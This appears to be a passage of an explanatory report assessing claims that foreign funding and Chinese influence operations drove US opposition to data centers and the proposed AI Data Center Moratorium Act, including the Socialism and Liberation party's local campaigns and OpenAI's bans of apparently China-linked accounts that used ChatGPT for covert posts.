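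The least transparent money in this dispute may be American. Food & Water Watch's two largest institutional donors in 2023 were the Columbus Foundation in Ohio, which gave $6.1 million, and the Santa Barbara Foundation in California, which gave $2.15 million. The Columbus Foundation runs about 1,500 donor-advised funds, which hide the original donors, as they do for some of BPI's own grants. Power the Future thinks the Santa Barbara money came through such a fund too. Food & Water Watch doesn't publish its individual donors' names. They could include a foreigner, but no one has found evidence of that. Power the Future, a 501(c)(4), doesn't have to publish its donors' names either.

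### What foreigners may legally fund

Federal law prohibits foreign nationals from contributing to candidates or spending money to influence elections, directly or through someone else. It generally lets them give to American nonprofits that campaign on policy, so foreign money can pay for research, protests, lawsuits, issue advertising and some lobbying. Sutherland, who wants tighter rules, told Congress that foreign funding of policy advocacy through nonprofits "is not prohibited".

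Since 2024, nine states, including Indiana, Ohio and Wyoming, have banned foreign nationals from contributing directly or indirectly to state ballot measure campaigns. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) could also apply if an American group lobbied at a foreign foundation's request, but an ordinary grant without such a request would not be enough.

Lyman proposes that Congress require public disclosure of foreign funding of nonprofits that work on policy. This would help most with pooled funds, if the law made them report which foreign donors funded which grants. It would add little to what is already public about Oak and the Wyss Foundation. If the donors behind Food & Water Watch's $8.25 million are American, the law would leave them anonymous.

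## The coalition letter, the moratorium bill and the Senate panel

Lyman connects Food & Water Watch's coalition letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), to the moratorium bill. The group organized the letter openly. It is listed first among the signatories, as "Letter Convener", and its policy director's email address is just above the names.

The signatories' only demand was a national halt to approving and building new data centers until "adequate regulations" were in place. They warned that tripling the number of data centers in five years would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. They also blamed data centers for most of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. They did not mention fuel prices or the cost of repairing the grid as causes, nor did they mention China.

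| Date | Event | Days after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | More than 230 groups send the letter to Congress | 0 |
| 16 December 2025 | Sanders calls for a moratorium | 8 |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders introduces the Moratorium Act in the Senate | 107 |
| 29 April 2026 | Sanders holds his panel on the dangers of AI | 142 |
| 24 June 2026 | Ocasio-Cortez introduces the House version | 198 |

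Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to back a national moratorium, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. His reasons mostly differed from the groups'. In a video described in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction*, he asked who was pushing AI and what it would do to the working class, and he worried about children who turn to it for emotional support. In a February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about water and electricity costs but said these weren't the only concerns.

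### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. The halt would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed legislation that expressly ended it and met several conditions:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release.
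- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, and the government would need policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

Lyman writes that the letter's demands "track closely" with this part of the bill. Both call for a halt, and the groups had also complained about utility bills, pollution and lost jobs. But the groups had not asked for federal approval of AI products, and they wanted to stop all new data centers, not only those for AI. The bill's findings are mostly warnings about AI from people such as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology. Only one finding concerns a data center's electricity use, and none concerns water. The letter was probably one of several sources for the bill.

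The Bitcoin industry has a stake in the bill because of how it defines an AI data center. A site would count if it drew more than 20 megawatts and cooled its hardware by submerging it in liquid, even if it ran no AI. Some large Bitcoin mines work this way, including one in Texas that belongs to Lyman's former employer, Riot, so the bill could stop them from expanding. The groups behind the letter, including the National Coalition Against Cryptomining, had also complained about an "AI and crypto frenzy".

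Neither version of the bill is known to have left committee. Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, raised the idea of Chinese influence in March.

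The bill's prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 17 November, Representative Jim McGovern and other House Democrats urged its passage at a Food & Water Watch event, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called for a moratorium of his own the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the House bill will lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and President Trump could veto it.

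### The 107 days

Lyman sees the 107 days between the letter and the bill as an "efficiency" typical of coordinated advocacy, but he doesn't say how long a bill normally takes to follow a letter. It's not clear that there is a normal interval, because most letters to Congress never lead to a bill. Masley replies that three and a half months is a long time.

The Green New Deal is one comparison. Climate activists occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018 to demand one, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a resolution 86 days later. The resolution was easier to write than a law because it was not binding, but the Moratorium Act is also fairly short because its sponsors left the regulation of AI to later legislation. One example can't establish what is normal, but it suggests that 107 days is not unusual.

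The number also depends on the start and end dates. Counting from Food & Water Watch's first call for a moratorium, in October 2025, gives 153 days. The House version came three months later.

Sanders made his announcement eight days after the letter, which is a better sign of coordination. Food & Water Watch may well have spoken to his office beforehand, as advocacy groups often do. In June it sent Congress a second letter, with more than 520 signatories, and announced a new national coalition in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

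Lyman is right that coordinated advocacy helped produce the bill, but he didn't need to infer it from the dates. The dates aren't evidence of foreign direction, because they would be the same if an American group had persuaded an American senator on its own. A fast bill would be evidence of foreign direction only if foreign governments could get bills introduced faster than domestic lobbyists can, and there is no reason to think they can.

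Lyman draws a similar inference from two organizing guides that American nonprofits published within weeks of each other, one by the AI Now Institute in December 2025 and one by MediaJustice in January 2026. He calls them "coordinated playbooks" but grants that "the intellectual layer is domestic". The foreign connection he cites is a fund that supports "exactly the kind" of local groups that might use the guides. The fund's parent organization has received money from Wyss. Lyman doesn't name a local group that received money from the fund and used a guide.

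### Who signed the letter

The signatories include an Iowa group called 100 Grannies, an acupuncture business in Florida and a hiking club on Long Island. More than 50 are from New York State. Only one is listed under Virginia, where residents had been fighting data centers for years. Only one signatory on the whole list has "data center" in its name, and many of the others formed to oppose fracking, pipelines or nuclear waste. The list seems to reflect Food & Water Watch's contacts more than where people were fighting data centers, which supports Lyman's view that established organizations drove the national campaign.

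Masley checked the 231 organizations on the list for ties to Singham's network and found two. The Institute for Policy Studies, whose climate program signed, thanked Singham as a donor in its 2015 annual report, and its tax filing for 2024 lists his wife, Jodie Evans, as a trustee. Medea Benjamin, who founded CodePink with Evans, is on the advisory board of Progressive Democrats of America. CodePink, The People's Forum and Tricontinental did not sign. Masley doesn't describe a systematic search of every group's finances, so he may have missed some ties.

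Lyman names six groups as signatories with European funding. Americans for Financial Reform and Greenpeace had money from Wyss, and the other four received Oak Foundation grants. Five of the six are on the list of signatories, but 350.org, the largest of the four Oak recipients, is not. Eight local groups with "350" in their names signed, but they are not the organization that received Oak's $7.5 million. Oak therefore funded three signatories, not four, and gave them about $10.9 million instead of $18.4 million.

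The American Energy Institute's list of European-funded groups adds two more signatories, Friends of the Earth and the John Muir Project. That makes seven, or about 3% of the signatories. The true number could be higher, because nobody has published a full account of their funding.

Masley counted signatories with ties to a network aligned with the Chinese government, while Lyman counted grants from private European foundations. Masley's finding of two such signatories therefore doesn't answer the complaint about European money, and European grants, however many there are, would not be evidence of Chinese involvement. Masley's conclusion that only two signatories seem to have "any ties to China at all" is also too broad, since he reports looking only for ties to Singham.

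Neither count measures influence over the letter. Without these nine groups, it would still have had more than 220 signatories and the same organizer.

### The two Chinese academics

Two speakers from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined Sanders's panel on 29 April online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University, where he heads Schwarzman College, an international graduate school.

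Both advise the Chinese government. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry, and Zeng is a member. Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. At one point Lyman calls them "officials", but "government advisers" would be more accurate.

Both are also well known abroad. Zeng served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and co-wrote, with Hinton and other leading researchers, a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. Anyone planning a discussion of AI governance with Chinese participants would probably consider them.

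Lyman puts more weight on their appearances in state media. In 2022 Zeng wrote a *China Daily* article that used Xi Jinping's phrase about a "shared future for mankind", and the *Global Times* has published him or his views at least four times since 2023. CGTN interviewed Xue in February 2025 about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and he argued that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Masley points out that all major Chinese media are owned by the state or supervised by the party, so any prominent professor who speaks to the press will appear in them.

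Their government roles are a better reason for caution, because neither man could easily criticize Beijing's AI policy in public. American viewers therefore had reason to be skeptical when Xue said that China's rules supported AI "in a balanced way".

Lyman makes two mistakes about Xue. He writes that the CGTN interview took place less than three months before the panel, but by his own date it was fourteen months earlier. He also claims that Xue repeated his criticism of export controls "on a US Senate platform". Xue did not mention chips or export controls in the panel transcript, which the China newsletter Pekingnology published in its post *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

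The two Chinese speakers also did not mention data centers or a moratorium. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China "inaccurate" and proposed that the two countries work together on safety. This view would suit Beijing, because Americans who don't think they are in a race have less reason to restrict China's technology. Zeng warned that nobody knows how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to build, but said he was not against powerful AI.

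Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal were much more insistent on slowing down than the Chinese speakers. Krueger put the risk of human extinction or something equally bad at over 50% if governments did nothing, and said "we absolutely need to stop it". Zeng told Krueger that he saw the future "in a very different picture", in which AI could learn to be altruistic.

### Whether the panel was a "culmination"

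The panel that Lyman considers the campaign's culmination took place 35 days after Sanders introduced the bill. In his conclusion, Lyman calls a moratorium the campaign's "legislative endpoint". A campaign for a moratorium would more naturally culminate in the bill or its passage than in a later discussion.

The panel also dealt with a different subject, how people could lose control of AI and whether governments could cooperate to prevent it. Sanders mentioned data centers only in passing, once when describing how much AI companies were spending and once as an example of the public starting to demand a say. Common Dreams reported that he continued his work on AI risk after the panel, planning another briefing with Hinton and Tegmark for 16 September.

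The panel and the bill are connected, though not in the way Lyman describes. The bill's findings quote a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zeng told the panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported a statement on superintelligence, apparently the same one. Sanders may therefore have found the Chinese speakers through Tegmark or other researchers who worry about AI, although he hasn't explained publicly how he chose them. Lyman hasn't explained it either, and doesn't describe anything the Chinese government, a European foundation or the Singham network did to bring the panel about.

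Before the event, the investor Marc Andreessen and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for whom Lyman used to write speeches, criticized the invitations. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet Xi, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", as Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was considering putting AI on the agenda for Trump's own summit with Xi. Lyman accepts that the two countries may someday have to negotiate over AI safety, so he and Sanders disagree partly about when to start.

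### Whether the bill would help China

Two Democratic senators think the bill would help China win the AI race. Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy", and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First", according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute. They were criticizing the bill's consequences, which could benefit China even if the Chinese government had nothing to do with the bill.

The criticism has some merit. The bill's findings cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as open to slowing AI down if other countries did the same, but the moratorium has no such condition. American construction would stop regardless of what China did. The halt could possibly last years, because Congress would have to pass ambitious laws on AI, labor and the environment before construction could resume.

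Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment to any country without comparable laws, if the equipment is for AI data centers or for training or running AI models at scale. Sanders's Senate office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the ban was meant to stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The ban would almost certainly cover China, since to be exempt its laws would have to provide for things like union jobs and community approval of data centers.

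The export ban goes against Beijing's position on chip controls, but that doesn't settle who would benefit from the bill. The ban would also cut off American allies, since few if any have comparable laws, and some might buy Chinese chips instead. A foreign government that expected the bill to fail could ignore the ban and welcome the publicity for local moratoriums. If the bill passed, China would gain time from the construction halt but lose whatever American hardware it could otherwise have bought. The net effect for China would depend on how long the halt lasted and how quickly Chinese companies could make their own chips.

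## The second report and the Party for Socialism and Liberation's local campaigns

The moratorium bill has not stopped any data centers, but city and county governments have. At the end of June 2026, BPI published a second report by Lyman, subtitled "The Singham Ground Game", about these local disputes. It focuses on the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist-Leninist party with ties to the Singham network. Masley criticizes both reports but thinks this one is clearly better than the first.

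According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's summary of its findings, PSL took part in 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states. BPI counts 14 of them as successful, five as still active and two as failures. It links the campaigns to ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four projects that officials rejected or developers abandoned. It values the delayed, reduced or blocked projects at about $23.6 billion.

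The Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release, *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (2026), treats PSL's organizing as the cause of the stalled and blocked projects. The report itself is more cautious. In a passage Masley quotes, it describes American opposition to data centers as "real and mostly homegrown". Both could be true, since a mostly homegrown movement could still owe some of its victories to an organized party. Whether this one does depends on what PSL did in each place and what would have happened without it.

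### How BPI chose and counted the campaigns

BPI's summary doesn't explain how Lyman found the campaigns on the list or whether he left any out. The list is good evidence that PSL has been active against data centers in many places, but it can't show whether PSL makes a difference, because PSL took part in every campaign on it, leaving none for comparison.

In the data behind BPI's interactive maps in *Anatomy of a Psy-op* (Lyman, 2026), eight of the 21 entries credit the account to BPI and either a PSL chapter or the party itself. The entries also link to local news stories, but those mostly cover the outcome. PSL wants recruits, so it has a reason to exaggerate its victories. In Cleveland, its chapter posted "WE WON" on the day the city denied a permit for a $1.6 billion data center. The city had cited a failed zoning review, and Lyman notes that local coverage did not credit any one group.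 BPI's argument also depends on PSL being effective, so both groups benefit if the party looks powerful.

A chapter is also more likely to publicize a campaign it won, so the list may be missing some losses. That makes it hard to rely on Lyman's conclusion that the party "wins far more often than not".

BPI grades the campaigns by outcome, but not by how much PSL contributed. It describes PSL's role in words, and the descriptions vary widely:

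- In Madison, Wisconsin, the radio station WORT-FM reported that PSL led a march through the state Capitol to demand a statewide moratorium.
- In Athens, Georgia, PSL was one of several organizers, and a member testified at the hearing.
- In Monterey Park, California, PSL's Los Angeles chapter was one of six partners in a coalition that campaigned for a permanent ban. About 86% of voters approved it.
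- In Box Elder County, Utah, PSL co-sponsored rallies against a huge gas-powered project. The developer agreed to roughly halve its footprint after the president of the state Senate demanded a 75% cut. The county then passed a moratorium that exempts the project.

BPI counts all four as successes. The $23.6 billion total comes from five projects and is supposed to cover only campaigns in which PSL was "a critical mobilizer", a term BPI doesn't define.

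| Place | Project value | Organizers, according to BPI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | A residents' group, with PSL alongside | The village declared the project infeasible and the developer withdrew in January 2026 |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | PSL led | The county paused permits in September 2025 and passed a two-year moratorium in July 2026 |
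| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | PSL and two other groups | The city rejected the project in August 2025, and it moved to county land |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | Two PSL chapters | The council rejected the rezoning in December 2025 |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | A residents' group led, and PSL "amplified" | Google withdrew in September 2025 |

BPI calls the total conservative because at least five other stalled or blocked projects had no published value. It also left out the Cleveland project, one in Denver worth over $250 million, and the Utah project, which could cost up to $100 billion. But including Franklin Township seems inconsistent with BPI's own standard, since a group that amplified someone else's campaign was probably not critical to it.

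### Prince George's County, Maryland

The strongest case for PSL's influence is in Prince George's County, just outside Washington. Lerner Enterprises, a real estate firm, wants to build a 4-million-square-foot data center complex on the site of the demolished Landover Mall, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Data Center Boom Raises Environmental Justice Concerns In Maryland*. In December 2025 the local public radio station, WAMU, ran a story headlined "This socialist party is leading the fight against data centers in Prince George's County." PSL's Washington-area chapter had trained residents to canvass their neighbors.

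BPI also credits PSL with a petition that gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Local reports describe a very similar petition by a resident, Taylor Frazier McCollum. Sayles, a staff writer at the AFRO newspaper, reported that McCollum started it in June 2025 and that more than 22,500 people had signed. WTOP News' *Dozens rally in Prince George’s County against data center project* (2025) also identifies McCollum as the petition's creator and describes her as leading the fight against the project. If this is the same petition, calling it PSL's is misleading, though PSL's canvassers may have collected many of the signatures.

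McCollum and PSL worked closely together. PSL organizer Toya Beacham spoke at an opponents' rally on 10 September 2025, and PSL provided many of the signs, according to The Washington Informer. Five days later, County Executive Aisha Braveboy paused data center projects. Streetcar Suburbs News attributes her order to rapidly growing public concern about the Landover site. It also describes an October press conference, held jointly by PSL and local advocates, that drew about 50 people.

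Other groups also took part. Black Explosion News' *‘I’m doing it for our collective future’* (2026) covers a University of Maryland panel that a student environmental justice group held in partnership with PSL and McCollum's "No Landover Data Center" movement. The NAACP published its own challenge to the findings of the county's data center task force. *The Cloud is Material*, an article in the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) publication Washington Socialist, describes socialist and environmental justice groups forming a coalition.

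The Daily Record's *Data centers spark ‘fight for the soul’* (2026) reports that county officials expected the project to bring in millions of dollars in tax revenue while the county faced budget deficits. Braveboy, however, called a 2021 law that sped up data center approvals "a huge mistake", according to BPI. Greenbelt News Review's *What’s the Deal with Data Centers?* attributes her pause, which was originally for six months, to "strong community opposition" without singling out a group.

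On 7 July 2026 the Prince George's County Council passed a two-year moratorium. WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026) reports that the council wanted more time to decide how the county should handle such projects. AFRO's *Prince George’s County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026) also cites environmental concerns and the need for research on long-term effects. *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development* (Azha, 2026) reports that the pause is the longest in Maryland.

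Lerner's project may still go ahead, so the $5 billion is best described as delayed. WCBM's *Prince George’s County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026) reported that by September a council member was urging the county to consider future data centers despite the moratorium. In early November, WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026) reported that another county decision could be a major obstacle for the Landover proposal, which suggests that it was still pending.

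Masley calls this the one clear case in which PSL was responsible for stopping or delaying a data center, although he later writes that it's unclear how much the campaign changed the outcome. PSL was clearly one of the main organizers. Its most likely effect was on timing, since an organized group can bring a complaint to officials' attention months earlier than scattered residents would.

### Charlotte, North Carolina

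PSL may also have led the opposition in Charlotte. According to Lyman, its chapter went door to door and ran a petition against two data centers that American Tower planned in a residential part of East Charlotte. It led a demonstration of about 50 people and brought supporters to a council meeting on 8 June 2026, where the council voted 11–0 for a 150-day moratorium. Lyman says the chapter worked with residents and "allied community groups", but doesn't name the groups.

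A unanimous vote makes it less likely that any one group was decisive. The moratorium would have passed even if five council members had changed sides. But a small group can have more influence over what reaches the council's agenda than over the vote itself. Dana Alhasan of PSL Charlotte claimed an effect on the agenda when she said that "the people" had applied enough pressure to get the council to consider a moratorium "in the first place".

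Lyman doesn't give any council member's reasons. Other local governments in North Carolina acted as well as Charlotte, and he cites a Carolina Public Press story headlined "Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments". Durham had unanimously passed a moratorium in May, and Cumberland County passed one 7–0 in June. PSL also took part in those campaigns, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

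Charlotte's moratorium was due to expire in early November unless the council extended it. PSL wants a permanent ban. The two projects have no published value, so Charlotte adds nothing to the $23.6 billion, even though PSL did more there than in some of the places BPI included.

### DeForest, Wisconsin

DeForest, a village near Madison, accounts for just over half of BPI's total. QTS, a data center company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, proposed a $12 billion campus on 1,600 acres that the village would have annexed from the neighboring town of Vienna.

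A residents' group called No Data Center in DeForest led the opposition, and PSL's Madison chapter "provided support", according to Masley. BPI largely agrees in its account of the campaign, saying that PSL "backed" the residents. But in its list of key statistics, BPI says the village turned the project down after "PSL Madison and residents" organized against it, which makes the party sound like the main organizer.

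Secrecy was also an important issue. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit news organization, investigated the nondisclosure agreements related to the deal, and the student newspaper *The Daily Cardinal* ran a headline about residents organizing "after emails go public". On 27 January 2026 the village declared the project "not feasible", and QTS withdrew.

The village would probably have reached the same decision without PSL, because it would still have faced an organized group of its own residents and embarrassing news coverage. PSL may have brought more people to meetings or given the residents useful advice, but BPI does not identify any decision that depended on that help.

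### Tucson, Arizona

In Tucson, PSL opposed a $3.6 billion development called Project Blue alongside the No Desert Data Center Coalition and the local chapter of DSA, a separate and much larger socialist organization. Lyman writes that the groups brought the project to light and filled city halls with residents. In August 2025 the city council voted 7–0 against annexing the site, and Amazon, the company linked to the project, withdrew that December.

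Lyman doesn't give the council's reasons or separate PSL's contribution from those of its two partners. The project also went ahead after moving to unincorporated land in Pima County, outside the city's control. BPI itself cites an article headlined "Construction begins on Project Blue, Pima County's first hyperscale data center".

BPI discloses the move and accurately counts the project as delayed by months. Because the project was only delayed, $3.6 billion is a very poor measure of the campaign's effect. The cost of the delay in Tucson would include extra planning, higher construction prices and months without revenue, but nobody has published an estimate.

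### Counting only the campaigns that PSL led

Of the five projects, BPI says outright that PSL led the campaign only in Prince George's County. Counting that project alone reduces the total from $23.6 billion to $5 billion, about 21% of the original figure. BPI names two PSL chapters and no other groups in Chandler, so PSL may have led that campaign too. Including Chandler brings the total to $7 billion.

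A more generous count could add Cleveland, since PSL is the only organizer BPI names there, for a total of $8.6 billion. It would also include Charlotte and perhaps Madison, but BPI gives no value for either. The total for PSL-led campaigns could therefore be somewhat higher, depending on what the projects in those cities are worth and what counts as leading a campaign.

These amounts also mix delays with rejections. The Landover project was apparently still pending in November, and Cleveland's developer lost a permit but could conceivably try again. But Chandler's council voted 7–0 to reject rezoning for a $2 billion project. Data Center Watch counted roughly $286 billion in blocked or delayed projects nationwide in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so $7 billion would be about 2% of that.

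### Taking part in a campaign and causing its result

Even where PSL led a campaign, it may not have changed the result, because others might have led the campaign instead or the council might have acted anyway. But a group with a minor role could change the outcome of a close vote.

PSL's record is especially hard to interpret because the party chooses which campaigns to join. Masley, who has attended many protests in Washington, says PSL tries to join nearly every popular protest to recruit members. If its chapters mostly join campaigns where residents are already angry, they will often be on the winning side even if they don't change any votes.

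According to the AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, grassroots opposition had stopped at least 13 data centers in Indiana by December 2025. BPI lists only one campaign there, in Franklin Township, and residents led it. The AI Now Institute wants to stop the expansion of data centers, so it may be too quick to credit grassroots groups. But the count suggests that Indiana's opponents could usually win without PSL, unless the party took part in many campaigns that BPI didn't find.

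Maryland offers another comparison:

- Frederick County acted around the same time as Prince George's, and both joined a "growing list" of counties, according to WCBM's *More Maryland counties take action, pausing data center development* (2026).
- Anne Arundel County's council unanimously passed a 15-month moratorium in September 2026, as Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, reported.
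- Baltimore County extended an existing moratorium by a year the next day, according to Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*.

None of the three is on BPI's list. The comparison is imperfect, because these votes came after the second report and PSL members may have taken part in some of the campaigns. Prince George's had also paused permits a year earlier, and if other counties followed its example, PSL's influence could have extended beyond the county. Still, Maryland counties seem to have had enough reasons of their own to act, and Prince George's would probably have adopted some kind of pause eventually.

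PSL also has two recorded defeats. In Sangamon County, Illinois, it rallied before the vote, but the county board voted 17–10 to approve a data center worth about $500 million. In Louisville, Kentucky, the party called supporters to a planning meeting, but the project still won approval. Any campaign can lose, so these defeats don't prove that PSL is ineffective, but they suggest that it can't stop a data center when local officials are determined to allow it.

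BPI doesn't cite officials who say PSL's organizing changed their minds, or compare many similar proposals with and without PSL involvement. Either would be better evidence of causation. BPI's evidence shows that the party is an energetic participant in the opposition and sometimes a leading one. PSL probably made some campaigns larger or faster, but the $23.6 billion figure doesn't measure how much.

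### The party's history and its ties to Singham

PSL began in 2004 as a split from the Workers World Party, another American communist party. Singham's large donations began thirteen years later, so he did not create it. BPI reports that the party's vote in presidential elections rose from 84,905 in 2020 to 167,772 in 2024, or about one vote in a thousand. PSL runs at least 28 storefront organizing hubs called Liberation Centers.

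The main foreign link is the heavy overlap between PSL's leaders and the executives of Singham-funded nonprofits such as The People's Forum. This overlap could help the party even if Singham never gives it money. For example, a nonprofit might pay someone to run classes on weekdays while she organizes for PSL in the evenings. Her salary may allow her to live in an expensive city and spend so much time on politics. Shared offices, mailing lists and video studios could also help the party.

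Masley points out that the second report does not show that Singham funds PSL directly. It relies on public statements by James "Fergie" Chambers, a wealthy Marxist who once organized alongside Singham but has since become disillusioned. Chambers says PSL completely controls The People's Forum and the media outlet BreakThrough News. He may have firsthand knowledge, but he may also hold a grudge.

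If Chambers is right, his claim complicates BPI's story. Singham's donations would support organizations that PSL runs, which is a closer connection than a few shared leaders. But the party would also be in charge of the nonprofits, and Singham might be a rich supporter who pays for what PSL already wanted to do. He could still influence the party, since a party that depends on one donor has reason to keep him happy. Chambers's statement doesn't settle who chose to campaign against data centers.

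*Why California Is a Crucial Artery in Beijing's Campaign Against American AI*, a follow-up article from Garry's List that refers to the second report as part of "our research", goes further by calling PSL Singham's "primary political vehicle" and its organizers his "footsoldiers". But it also says that much of PSL's funding is exempt from public reporting, so Americans "cannot see whether China or any other foreign actor" is paying for the campaigns. This is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but not evidence that China is paying.

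According to the same article, PSL takes positions aligned with the Chinese government and amplifies its messaging, which makes the suspicion easier to understand. But none of the 21 accounts describes Singham or a Chinese official paying or instructing a local chapter.

In the interviews that BPI quotes, PSL members give ordinary local reasons for their campaigns. Lexsiri Coronado of PSL Phoenix complained that customers, rather than the companies, would pay for the data centers' electricity. Isaac Lapac, a member in Fayetteville, North Carolina, wanted a moratorium to allow time for "the necessary discussion and research". Yifan Huang, who spoke for PSL in Prince George's County, said few people knew about the Landover project. Many residents with no connection to PSL have made the same complaints. The party's leaders could have other motives for encouraging the campaigns, but that wouldn't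 make these members insincere.

Masley thinks PSL might be about as active without Singham's money, but says he doesn't know. Payroll records could help answer this by showing how many of the party's organizers work for nonprofits that Singham funds, and whether they organized against data centers during paid hours. The prosecutors investigating Singham's finances may be able to obtain them. Someone would still have to work out which organizers would have volunteered anyway.

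## Covert accounts found by OpenAI, X and independent researchers

Lyman's first report had no data on fake accounts, but OpenAI published some about three weeks later. It had banned two groups of users, probably in China, who were using ChatGPT to write social media posts under false identities.

The rest of the allegation concerns people who work openly and whose aims are debatable, such as a *Global Times* editor or a PSL organizer. Someone in China who poses as an American to complain about American electricity bills is clearly trying to influence Americans without their knowing it, though it is less clear that many Americans saw the complaints.

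### The two groups that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026; PRC stands for the People's Republic of China) named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". The group's members wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for short comments and pictures, mostly in English, saying that data centers and AI were raising costs for ordinary Americans.

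In one request, the users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which power companies bid for payments in return for promising to have electricity available in a future year. Customers cover the cost through their bills. The users worked from a story in a real regional newspaper and told ChatGPT to emphasize that data centers were driving up prices and that households would pay. Apparently fake accounts then posted the strips on X, alongside links to real news stories.

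The auction was real too. It was held by PJM, the grid operator whose shortage *China Daily* also wrote about, and the price hit the cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. PJM still fell short of its reliability target. The main falsehood in these posts was the identity of the people posting them, although Lyman later told the Washington Free Beacon that Beijing had used "outright falsehoods" about data centers as well as bots. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, distinguishes disinformation, which is false, from "malinformation", which is true but shared to do harm. The auction posts are closer to malinformation.

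The other group, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", mostly produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technological dominance. Its members specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. The accounts that posted this material also interacted with a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Only Data Center Bandwagon was a campaign about data centers.

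### How OpenAI traced them to China

OpenAI doesn't allow access to ChatGPT from China, and both groups used VPNs to hide their location and get around this. The VPNs and the Simplified Chinese are fairly weak evidence, since plenty of people outside China use both. The internal work reports that the users asked ChatGPT to polish are much better evidence. One report they uploaded described their strategy for influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that platforms wouldn't detect. A report about Facebook recommended building believable personas, buying ads and keeping backup accounts.

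OpenAI concluded that the members of Data Center Bandwagon were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. It couldn't establish which institution the users behind Tech and Tariffs belonged to, though one of them called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and others used the vocabulary of China's public security system.

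The suspected contractor is the closest anyone has come to showing that activity against data centers was directed from abroad. The group's other work makes a government client more likely. Its members also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", which ChatGPT refused to write. A private company would probably have little reason to target Li unless it was working for the Chinese state or hoping to please it.

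OpenAI hasn't published any instruction from a client to post about data centers. A contractor hired to criticize the United States might choose its own subjects from the American news. A provincial office could also have ordered the posts without anyone in the central government knowing.

Masley reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University doubts the Chinese government would have used OpenAI's own product if it were serious about covertly shaping this debate. OpenAI noted that China's strategy for such operations emphasizes running Chinese models on local computers. But OpenAI had earlier caught someone associated with Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT to plan operations against Japan's prime minister. Linvill's point is therefore a better reason to think that the data center campaign was a low priority than to think that no government was involved.

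### How investigators judge reach

OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. "Breakout" means people outside the operation share its material. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, devised in 2020, has six categories. An operation is in Category One if its posts stay on one platform and nobody outside its own circle shares them. It moves up the scale if its material spreads to other platforms and communities, then to the news media, and then to celebrities. Category Six is for operations that provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

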